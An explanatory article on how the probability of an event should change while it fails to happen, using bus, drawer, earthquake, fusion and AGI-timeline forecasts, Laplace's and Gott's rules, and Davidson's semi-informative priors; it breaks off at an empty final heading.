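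A rising hazard can produce two feelings that seem to conflict. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a geneticist whose dean had said he might phone between 10 and 11. The geneticist was putting bottles of flies to sleep for a few minutes at a time to inspect them, and an interruption would let them wake and escape. By 10:30 he rightly thought the dean was less likely to call at all, but he was also right to be more nervous about starting another bottle.

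Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a tourist waiting for a late bus. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running, in which case the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves a similar puzzle, about a letter that may be in one of eight drawers, by adding imaginary drawers for the cases in which the letter is somewhere else. The same method gives the bus problem ten equally likely slots, six before midnight and four that stand for "no bus". After 15 minutes without a bus, three of the seven remaining slots are before midnight, so the chance of a bus has fallen from 60% to 43%. The chance that it comes in the next five minutes has risen from one in ten to one in seven.

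### Late reports and early signs

So far the forecaster has known at once whether the event has happened. If reports take a month to arrive, having none today shows only that the event hadn't happened a month ago. A 30% forecast with a constant hazard then stays at 30% for the first month, and after that it equals what the forecast without a delay was a month earlier. It is 18.8% after six months instead of 16.3%, and 5.8% after eleven instead of 2.9%. At the deadline it is still 2.9%, because the event may have happened in the final month. This assumes that reports arriving after the deadline still count. If only reports published by the deadline count, the forecaster is predicting publication rather than the event, and the forecast must reach zero at the deadline if nothing has been published.

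Visible preparations have the opposite effect and make an uneventful period more informative. Suppose every attack comes three months after the start of a visible troop build-up, only half of build-ups lead to an attack, and there will be at most one build-up. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of an attack within a year must then give a 60% chance that a build-up starts within nine months. If the hazard of a build-up is constant over those nine months and none has started after six, the chance of an attack by the deadline falls to 13.2%. If none has started after nine months, the chance is zero, even though the deadline is still three months away.

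The compensating jump also changes, because the forecast rises to 50% when the build-up starts and then goes to 100% or back to zero three months later. Someone who looked only at the date of the attack would miss most of what the forecaster had learned. In practice, few signs are this clear. An army can disguise a build-up as an exercise, and some attacks need little preparation, so the forecast should fall quickly but not quite reach zero early.

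### Questions without time decay

A forecast about an election next June will change with the polls, but it won't fall just because time passes. This holds only when the outcome is settled on the date in the question. "Will a fusion plant be running on December 31, 2030?" also names a fixed date, but the plant has to start first, so the forecast will fall if 2029 and most of 2030 pass without one.

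A rolling window, such as the next month, never runs out either. *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* reports an estimate by Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, that a person in London had a 24-in-a-million chance of dying in a nuclear explosion in the next month. If the danger had stayed the same, the right forecast a month later would also have been 24 in a million. *Decay Functions* puts the chance of a major earthquake in Seattle in the next month at about the same level in January as in December. Such a forecast rises or falls with the hazard.

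A forecast of which of two events will come first can rise, fall or stay flat while neither has happened. One example is "Will fusion power reach a grid before a human being lands on Mars?" If both hazards are constant, the forecast stays flat. During a period when a plant could start but no spacecraft could land, each month without a plant lowers the forecast. When a landing is possible but a plant isn't, each month without a landing raises it. Alternating such periods and adjusting the hazards can produce any curve between 0 and 100%, and the forecast is a martingale throughout. A smooth trend is therefore very weak evidence of how good or bad the forecasting is.

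### Is a steady trend a sign of bad forecasting?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, complained in a Facebook post of watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" toward views that a slightly better reasoner had reached six years earlier. The better reasoner's beliefs, he wrote, would then be "a random epistemic walk". He also asked whether Metaculus would do better to predict what its forecast would be in three years.

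Gregory Lewis answered Yudkowsky in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022). A forecast has to equal the average of its possible future values, but a likely small move one way can be balanced by an unlikely large move the other way. Deadline questions are his clearest example. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is more careful than his Facebook post, since it says only that nobody can expect evidence to shift their beliefs "(on average)" in a particular direction. A random walk that is equally likely to go up or down meets that condition, and so does the 30% forecast that sinks for a year.

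Lewis goes further, arguing that any forecast other than 50% should usually drift towards whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. If 60% was right, Lewis reasons, the next piece of evidence would probably favour Macron too, so the forecast might rise to 63% more often than it fell to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, the rise must be twice as likely as the fall.

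This second argument fits elections better than deadlines. An event with a 60% chance of happening within a year, at a constant hazard, will probably happen, but the forecast has a 93% chance of being lower in a month. If the event happens in December, the forecast will have moved away from the truth for eleven months. A weaker claim is true in general. Averaged over all the futures in which the event happens, the later forecast is at least as high as today's. In the original 30% example, that average is 62% after six months, with slightly more than half of the forecasts at 100% and the rest at 16.3%. The forecast can still typically move the wrong way if evidence for the event arrives all at once rather than gradually.

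Lewis also doubts that moving before the crowd shows much skill. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 90% to each of ten events, and one overconfident person gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd's forecast rises towards that person's, which makes them seem to have known early. But their Brier score over all ten events is worse than the crowd's, 0.196 against 0.180 (lower is better), because the one miss hurts their score more than the nine hits help it.

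One reader defended Yudkowsky by taking his remark to be about a particular failure, that Metaculus users had moved their AI timelines so much after advances they should have seen coming. Another replied that the words plainly describe updating in general. A third conceded that Yudkowsky was wrong about the random walk but argued that steady trends are still evidence of sluggishness. People often take in news too slowly, and this produces such trends, so a trend is more likely if a crowd is sluggish than if it updates correctly. The commenter guessed at a ratio of two to one for the Metaculus forecasts in question and admitted that the number was made up.

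The objection is sound, but its force depends heavily on the type of question. If a trend is twice as likely from a sluggish forecaster as from a sound one, someone who had thought sluggishness as likely as not would raise its probability to 67%. On a deadline question where nothing has happened, a sound forecaster's numbers would almost always fall too, so the direction of the trend is hardly any evidence of sluggishness. The speed of the fall is more informative, as it was for Kyiv, but even that can't distinguish slow learning from a hazard that really was falling. Lewis answers that only a record of many resolved questions can show whether a forecaster is sluggish.

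## What does an event's continued absence say about its arrival?

Many people forecast a date instead of a probability, such as the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. An empty year lowers their probability for every fixed deadline, and for the same reason it pushes their dates later. Once time t has passed without the event, its chance of happening by a later time s is the period probability from t to s, worked out from the original curve F:

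(F(s) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

A quantile is the date at which this chance reaches a chosen level q, so the median is the quantile for 50%. Setting the fraction equal to q and solving for F(s) gives

F(s) = q + (1 − q) × F(t)

The new date for quantile q is therefore the old date for quantile q + (1 − q)F(t). That number is never smaller than q, so no quantile of the arrival date moves earlier.

Suppose the forecaster who gave 10% within one year, 40% within four and 70% within ten sees the first year pass without the event. The chance by the four-year deadline falls to 33.3%, and the chance by the ten-year deadline falls to 66.7%. The original curve had reached 10% by the end of the first year, so the new median is the date at which that curve reached 55%, halfway from 10% to 100%. With a constant hazard rate between the stated dates, the median moves from about 5.6 to about 6.5 years after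 the original forecast, and the date for a 10% chance moves from 1.0 to 1.8 years. If the forecaster's median had instead moved earlier during that year, something other than the passage of time must have changed their mind.

A forecast's median date can also disappear as time passes without the event. Someone who gives fusion power a 60% chance of ever reaching a grid has a median date at first. If the years that held the first 20 percentage points pass without a plant, the chance that it ever happens falls to 40/80, or 50%. If the chance falls any further, the forecaster no longer has a median date, because the event is now more likely never to happen than to happen.

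### Is the event getting closer?

In the 10/40/70 example, the median moved 0.9 years later while a full year passed, so the median remaining time shrank slightly, from 5.6 years to 5.5. The forecaster can therefore consistently give a later date for the event and a shorter wait until it happens.

How fast the date slips depends on the hazard rate at two moments. Between now (t) and the median date (m), the survival probability has to halve, so the hazard over that stretch must add up to ln 2, about 0.69. As time passes without the event, a slice of hazard drops out at the near end, and the median date has to move out far enough to replace it at the far end. It therefore moves at a speed of

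h(t) / h(m)

years per year. With a constant hazard the two rates are equal and the date slips one year per year. With a rising hazard it slips less, because an hour of risk later on is worth more than an hour of risk now, and with a falling hazard it slips more.

Each column in the next table starts with a 50% chance that the event happens within ten years. The rising hazard is proportional to the elapsed time, and the falling hazard is inversely proportional to the square root of the elapsed time. The first number in each entry is the median date, counted from the original forecast, and the number in brackets is the median remaining time.

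| Years without the event | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) |
| 5 | 15 (10) | 11.2 (6.2) | 29.1 (24.1) |
| 10 | 20 (10) | 14.1 (4.1) | 40 (30) |
| 20 | 30 (10) | 22.4 (2.4) | 58.3 (38.3) |

All three forecasters started with the same median and then saw twenty years pass without the event. One now expects it in a couple of years and another in about four decades, because what the absence implies depends on how the forecaster thinks the hazard changes over time.

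### A letter that may not be in the desk

The table assumes that the event happens eventually. The desk problem of Falk and colleagues drops that assumption. An assistant puts 80% of letters in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and leaves the other 20% somewhere else. You look for one letter by opening the drawers one at a time. As with the late bus, you can treat "somewhere else" as two imaginary drawers, which makes ten equally likely drawers in all.

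| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer | Drawer by which you have at least an even chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | fifth |
| 1 | 77.8% | 11.1% | sixth |
| 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% | seventh |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% | none |

With each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the next one rises, because fewer drawers are left to share the probability, even as the chance that it is in the desk at all falls, because an empty drawer is evidence that the letter is elsewhere. The median moves later more slowly than the search advances, as it should with a rising hazard, until the chance that the letter is in the desk drops below one half and there is no longer a median.

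Falk and colleagues gave this problem and their late-bus problem to 61 students. Each student answered one question about the whole desk or the whole wait, and one about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Thirty-five students correctly judged that the overall chance fell as the search or wait continued, and 27 correctly judged that the chance for the next drawer or five minutes rose, but only 12 got both right. Nobody gave a fully correct set of numbers.

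Two thirds of the answers (81 of 122) kept a probability constant when it should have changed. Some students kept the chance for the whole desk at 80%. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the desk's chance for every empty drawer, which leaves 10% after seven drawers when the right answer is 33%. The first group would be too hopeful as they searched, and the second would give up too early. Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics teaching was partly to blame. The students had all learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some applied this lesson to the desk, where each empty drawer does change the chances for the rest.

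People did better with a more concrete version that described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. In one survey, 18 of 54 people answered correctly. In a second survey of 109 students, 44% were right about the whole desk and 67% about the next drawer. But none of these 163 people then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. Falk and colleagues attribute this to locked drawers having no natural counterpart in the bus story, where the doubt is about whether the route still runs. Teigen and Keren (2007) later tried an even simpler bus question. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. His chance of catching it is 50%, since only those two equally likely cases are left, but most people answered 10% or 90%.

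The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only because the search has a last drawer. Suppose the searcher instead opens one of the eight drawers at random each time, perhaps one they have already tried. Then both chances fall. After seven failures, there is a 61% chance that the letter is in the desk, but only a 7.6% chance that the next attempt will find it, down from 10%. Work on an invention that may prove impossible and has no known final step is often more like this random search.

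### Not knowing the hazard

So far the forecaster has known the hazard rate, or at least its shape and size. For a technology nobody has built, they know neither, so each year without it is evidence about the rate. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) illustrates this with a coin tossed once a year to decide whether AI arrives. Fifty-six years without AI would be nearly impossible if the coin came up "AI" 90% of the time, and would have a 0.3% chance if it did so 10% of the time. Such a run would be unsurprising at 1% and almost certain at one in a million. The years without AI are therefore strong evidence against high rates but hardly help distinguish between low ones.

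A gamma distribution makes this calculation simple. Let λ be a constant hazard rate whose value the forecaster doesn't know, and give each value a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The average rate is a/b. The numbers a and b work roughly like a record of a events in b years. If the rate is λ, the chance of t years without the event is e^(−λt), so after t empty years the forecaster multiplies each weight by that factor. The result is another gamma distribution, with the same a and with b + t in place of b. Averaging the chance of surviving s more years over all values of λ then gives

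P(no event in the next s years) = ((b + t) / (b + t + s))^a

The next table compares three forecasters who start with an average rate of 10% a year. Each cell gives the chance that the event happens in the next ten years, followed by the median time until it happens.

| Empty years so far | Rate known to be 10% | a = 4, b = 40 | a = 1, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63%, 6.9 years | 59%, 7.6 years | 50%, 10 years |
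| 10 | 63%, 6.9 years | 52%, 9.5 years | 33%, 20 years |
| 40 | 63%, 6.9 years | 38%, 15 years | 17%, 50 years |

The forecaster in the last column is the least sure of the rate and learns the most from the event's absence. Each year without the event adds a year to this forecaster's median remaining time, so the median date moves two years later.

The same arithmetic made Ann and Ben's average hazard fall, but here one person is weighing the different possible hazards. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) stresses that the object itself doesn't have to change. A radioactive atom of an unknown isotope doesn't become more stable by going a century without decaying, but the observer learns that it is probably one of the long-lived isotopes.

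Ord also shows that uncertainty about the hazard rate can make the median remaining time grow as the absence continues, even if the hazard is rising. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to the elapsed time, and the forecaster considers every slope from zero to some maximum equally likely. After a long absence, the median remaining time is about 41% of the time already elapsed. If the slope were known, the median would shrink as time passed, as in the first table. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as the human death rate does in later life. With a constant hazard, the effect eventually fades if the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some minimum, because continued absence can't lower the estimate below that minimum.

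### Predicting the wait from the wait so far

Some well-known rules try to forecast an ending from nothing but the time elapsed. The oldest comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked in the early nineteenth century how likely an unbroken run is to end at the next attempt. He supposed that every attempt has the same unknown chance of ending the run, and that all values from 0 to 100% are equally likely at first. After n attempts, the chance that the next one ends the run is

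1 / (n + 2)

and the chance that the run survives s more attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + s). This is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b equal to the length of one attempt.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Counting one attempt per year from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, he had 64 failures and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then explained that nobody should trust that figure, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. If each attempt lasted two years, the ten-year figure would be 83%, and if it lasted a month, 99%. This happens because choosing the length of an attempt means choosing b in the gamma formula, and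 a b of one year amounts to expecting an even chance of success within a year.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott estimated how long something will last from its present age alone, without counting attempts. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, and so a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again. There is a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. Gott first tried this in 1969 on the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave a 50% chance that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. This range assumes that he saw the wall during the middle half of its life. It fell 20 years later.

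Gott also gave a Bayesian version. He started by treating every order of magnitude of lifespan as equally likely, then gave less weight to long lifespans because a random visitor is less likely to find them at any particular age. The chance that something of age t survives for another s years is then t/(t + s). This is the gamma formula with a = 1 and b = 0. For AGI in 2020, it gives a 16/80, or 20%, chance of arrival by 2036, almost the same as Laplace's rule.

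The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have more time left. Benoît Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb stated it as a rule about averages, so a book that has been in print for forty years will, on average, stay in print for another forty. Gott's argument gives the same rule for the median. Ord points out that the two rules can't both hold. If the average remaining life always equals the age, the median is only about 41% of the age, and if the median always equals the age, the average is infinite. Either rule can be applied to an event's arrival by treating its absence as the thing that lasts.

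Gott's predictions have mostly been right, but they are so wide that this isn't hard. For a play that has run for one year, his 95% limits on the rest of its run are nine days and 39 years. On the day his paper came out, 44 plays were running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his limits. The reigns of about 94% of the 313 world leaders then in power also fall within his limits, assuming that none of the few still in office stays past the age of 100.

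Ord's deeper criticism is that the estimate would be well calibrated even where it is useless. Suppose you predicted everyone's remaining life once a year and always answered with their present age. You would be too low in the first half of each life and too high in the second, so your errors would balance. But you would have told ten-year-olds that they had ten years left and eighty-year-olds that they had eighty. A life table does far better, and anyone who has one learns almost nothing from one more person's survival. Gott's rule works as a first guess for someone who knows only the age, but it is no longer the right answer once they know anything else.

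Even the age can be hard to determine. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a blog post about the wooden carts that once took bathers into the sea, discusses how to define the thing whose age matters. People also may not ask about an arrival at random moments during the wait. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that interest in a technology grows as it approaches, so most people who ask when it will arrive live near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially, the typical one asks only one doubling time before the arrival. That would make AGI much closer than Gott's rule implies, but only if the interest does lead up to an arrival, since a long-lived fad would attract the same growing interest.

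### Overdue earthquakes

Seismologists have data on repeated waits between earthquakes but have still disagreed about what a long wait implies. The usual intuition is that an earthquake becomes overdue because the plates keep adding stress to the fault. The hazard should then rise with the time since the last rupture, and the expected remaining wait should shrink.

Davis, Jackson and Kagan (1989), in *The longer it has been since the last earthquake*, found that under their model the expected wait until the next earthquake can lengthen, rather than shorten, as a quiet period continues. They assumed that the intervals between earthquakes on a fault follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the interval follows a bell curve. Unlike earlier methods, theirs used the current quiet period, or drought, to estimate the typical interval, and averaged over possible values of the mean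 and variance. Both changes could greatly alter the probabilities, especially for long droughts in places with few recorded earthquakes.

The lognormal curve can produce this result even when its parameters are known. Suppose the median interval is 100 years. If intervals are fairly regular, with two thirds of them between 61 and 165 years, the median remaining time is 40 years after one century of quiet, 38 after two and 46 after four. If they are irregular, with two thirds between 37 and 272 years, the median remaining time is 96 years after one century, 120 after two and 167 after four. In the regular case the fault does become overdue, since the median remaining time falls for a long time before it starts to rise.

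In *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, Sornette and Knopoff worked out how the expected remaining wait changes as the quiet continues. If the intervals between earthquakes follow an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard, the expected wait stays the same. It eventually shrinks if very long intervals are rarer than under an exponential, and eventually grows if they are more common.

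Even a constant hazard lengthens the wait when someone has to estimate it from the record. Suppose a fault has had four complete intervals totalling 400 years, followed by 200 years of quiet. Dividing all 600 years by the four completed intervals gives an average of 150 years, up from 100 at the start of the quiet period. (Sornette and Knopoff divide by five, which counts the unfinished interval as a finished one and gives 120 instead of 80. The estimate rises with the quiet either way.)

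The answer depends on intervals between events that are longer than any in the record. Sornette and Knopoff show that putting an upper limit on these intervals can make the expected remaining wait shrink as time passes instead of growing, but no finite set of observations can establish that such a limit exists. They conclude that extrapolating from short records is very dangerous.

Tests against real earthquakes have produced evidence against both sides. In *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1991) checked a 1979 forecast that had marked zones around the Pacific as having high, medium or low potential, on the theory that long-quiet zones were the most dangerous. The more than 40 large earthquakes of the following decade led them to reject the theory. But California's fastest-moving faults have gone a century without a large earthquake, and this led Jackson, one of the three people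 behind the 1989 model, to doubt that model's central assumption. According to *Can Earthquake Clustering Explain the Paleo-Event Hiatus in California?* (2019), he argued in 2014 that neither a constant hazard nor a lognormal distribution could account for the gap if distant sites behave independently.

### Sixty-four years without AGI

AGI has never arrived before, so Davidson could not base his prior on past arrivals. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort the field was making and that it had not yet succeeded. He kept Laplace's structure of repeated attempts and replaced its fixed assumptions with four inputs: the chance of success on the first attempt, how quickly failures should change that estimate, when to start counting, and what counts as an attempt.

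With a year as one attempt, his central value for the first input was 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based it on comparisons that he called fairly weak. Eleven ambitious scientific and technological projects that had succeeded took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures had a chance of about 1/170 of being solved in a given year. For the second input he preferred a setting that corresponds to a = 1 in the gamma formula. A first-year chance of 1/N then makes b equal to N − 1 years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

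16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

The start date matters much less here than under Laplace's rule, which gives 7% by 2036 if the count starts in 1800 and 43% if it starts in 2000. Davidson's results for various dates were as follows.

| Start of the count | First-year chance of 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
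| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |

The year 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1945 is Davidson's date for the first digital computer. The last row is for someone who thinks people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies. Davidson considers it misleading because it counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research, and he suggests weighting years by population, economic growth or technological progress.

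The definition of an attempt makes a bigger difference. If attempts depend on the growth of research effort instead of the calendar, the central estimate rises to 8%, and if they depend on the growth of computing power, it rises to 15%. Both were growing quickly, so the years before 2036 would contain many attempts, which means a higher hazard per calendar year. Davidson combined the three definitions, gave some weight to a start in 2000 and a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

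One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework, called the prior useless because AI research has no clear first attempt whose chance of success anyone could sensibly judge. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but the input can be stated without mentioning a first attempt. A first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within the first century, which people can at least compare with other fields. More seriously, as Davidson acknowledges, the framework ignores how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term figures too high, since AI systems were then far from AGI. Rapid progress would be a reason to raise the figures, and the framework would miss that too.

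An event's absence alone should do little to change the yearly chance estimated by someone who never expected quick success. If that chance starts at 1/300, sixty-four years without AGI lower it only to 1/364, while Laplace's rule would lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts AGI by 2036 below about 5% on this kind of reasoning must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Five more years without AGI would lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369 and the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. The forecast would fall almost entirely because eleven years would be left instead of sixteen.

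## Can a forecast of "twenty years away" stay the same for decades?

A forecast of "twenty years away" can stay the same for decades without being a mistake. If the hazard rate is known and constant, the median date moves one year later with each year that passes without the event happening. But few people who say "twenty years" have such a hazard rate in mind. Sceptics joke that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s, and fusion researchers hear the same joke about power stations, usually with thirty years, but past predictions have varied more than these jokes suggest.

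### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 AI predictions, dating back to the 1950s, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of these gave a date for machines with human-level abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the year given for a 50% chance, the midpoint of a range, or the median date from a group of experts. He had to guess how to read some wordings, such as "within thirty years", which means fifteen years if it describes a range but thirty if it gives an end date.

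Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. This was the most common range, but predictions often differed by fifty years. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

This clustering pools predictions from six decades, so it doesn't show that the predicted dates receded. If people had kept to the same dates throughout, later predictions would have left less time to go. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection by the research group AI Impacts, contains 65 predictions and shows no such shortening. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it left was 0.13, whereas a fixed date would make it strongly negative. The dates therefore moved later, about as fast as time passed. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence of what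 happens over seventy. The six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic, and all left less than thirty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in the range from 16 to 25 years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight options. That entry apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

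Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what each person actually did.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The overall clustering remains after the correction, but AGI researchers and futurists account for much of it. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to say more than 75 years as to say 10 to 25. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

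Another common claim is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of MIT, who compared public predictions of uploading human minds into computers with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched, but nobody kept the data. For human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the claim were true, older people would also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait. The claim may still hold for uploading, which would save a person from death more directly.

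### What computer scientists expected in 1972

The early predictions that people remember come from a handful of optimists. In 1972, a poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when they expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence, and the researcher Donald Michie published the results. According to Muehlhauser's 2016 history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years.

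Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in the poll was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. She counts 63 answers in the poll and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used. So the poll is much better evidence of what researchers thought in the 1970s than those predictions, and most researchers were not saying "twenty years".

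The poll is less useful for measuring how fast the date receded. It seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen fifty. The true median could lie between 1992 and 2022. In a survey published in 2014, the most-cited living AI scientists gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The date therefore slipped by between 28 and 58 years over about four decades, and the predicted wait could have shrunk, stayed the same or grown. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, and that his paper gives few details of the method.

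### Fusion forecasts

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 statements from 1986 to 2022 and fitted curves to how many years away each one put fusion. Their curve for the first fusion power on a grid gives the following figures.

| Year of the forecast | Years left | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
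| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

On these figures, the date moved 19 years later in the first decade, about ten years later in the second and not at all in the third. Time passing without a plant can only push a median date later, so a date that stays the same for ten years implies good news during that time. Takeda and colleagues suggest that progress in public programmes and the arrival of private companies changed expectations after about 2010.

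The evidence behind the table is weak. Only one of the statements about first power dates from before 2000, so the figure for 1992 depends heavily on it. About a dozen of the 45 entries just quote the joke. One is a 2011 book written "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", which Takeda and colleagues counted as a forecast of fifty years. They assumed that anyone who quotes such a number probably shares the sentiment, which is plainly wrong for that book. Several recent entries report the targets of fusion companies, which have reasons to sound optimistic. Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes publicity suggesting commercial fusion within ten to twenty years.

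### When repeating the forecast is coherent

Suppose someone says every year that an event has an even chance of happening within twenty years. If they are certain that the hazard rate is constant at ln 2/20, or about 3.5% a year, they can repeat this forever without contradicting themselves.

But they must also accept what this hazard implies about the past. Every twenty years without the event is like losing a coin toss, and seventy years without it is like losing three and a half tosses in a row:

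(1/2)^(70/20) = 8.8%

If the forecaster's rate gave seventy years without the event a 9% chance, the wait could be bad luck, but the forecaster should question the rate. A rate of 1% a year would have given the same wait a 50% chance. Someone who at first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one only a 15% chance of being right.

A forecaster who is uncertain of the hazard has to learn it from the years that pass without the event. With a = 1 and b = 20, the gamma formula gives this forecaster a median wait that starts at twenty years and grows by one year for each year without the event. The table compares this forecaster with the one who is certain of the rate.

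| Empty years so far | Chance of such a run at 3.5% a year | Median wait, rate known | Median wait, rate learned | Evidence needed to bring the learned wait back to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 years | 20 years | none |
| 20 | 50% | 20 years | 40 years | 2 to 1 |
| 40 | 25% | 20 years | 60 years | 3 to 1 |
| 70 | 9% | 20 years | 90 years | 4.5 to 1 |

After seventy years without the event, the learner gives it an 18% chance of happening in the next twenty. To return to 50%, they need other evidence that is 4.5 times as likely if the event will come within twenty years as if it won't. A working prototype could easily be evidence that strong. So a person who still says "twenty years" after a very long wait may be right if they can point to progress that offsets the wait. It would be odd, though, for progress to offset the wait exactly in every decade, so the forecast should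 lengthen when there is less progress than that and shorten when there is more.

A letter in Physics Today describes fusion forecasts that grew longer over time. Its author, who had worked with fusion research for sixty years, recalled that the reactor was said to be ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty years away after twenty, and thirty years away after thirty. Gott's rule gives the same answers, so the forecasts match those of someone whose only evidence was that the reactor had not yet arrived, though the forecasters may have reasoned differently. The author adds that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

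### Why a narrow forecast can't recede

"Twenty years away" often sounds more precise than a median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an event happens between 15 and 25 years from now, with 5% before that and 5% after. Ten years pass without the event, and the forecaster repeats the same forecast. The original forecast implied about a 95% chance of the event in the fifteen years after that point, but the repeated one gives the same period a 5% chance.

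News can justify such a change, but a forecaster should expect such news only rarely. A sound forecast of 95% has at most a 5.3% chance of falling to 5%, whatever news arrives. The chance of this happening to two forecasts in a row is at most 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. Someone who has moved a narrow forecast back three or four times was almost certainly overconfident.

If years pass without the event or any other news, the whole forecast, and not just its median, can stay the same only if the hazard is constant. With a median of twenty years, such a forecast is very wide. The event has a 17% chance of happening between 15 and 25 years from now, and the central 90% interval runs from a year and a half to 86 years.

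A forecast date can also move later because the forecast counts years from an event that hasn't happened yet. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints fusion researcher David Rose's 1968 prediction that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. If development had still not begun in 1978, Rose could have kept the 20 to 30 years and revised only the start date. His forecast for the grid would then have been at least as uncertain as his forecast for the start.

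### One forecaster or many?

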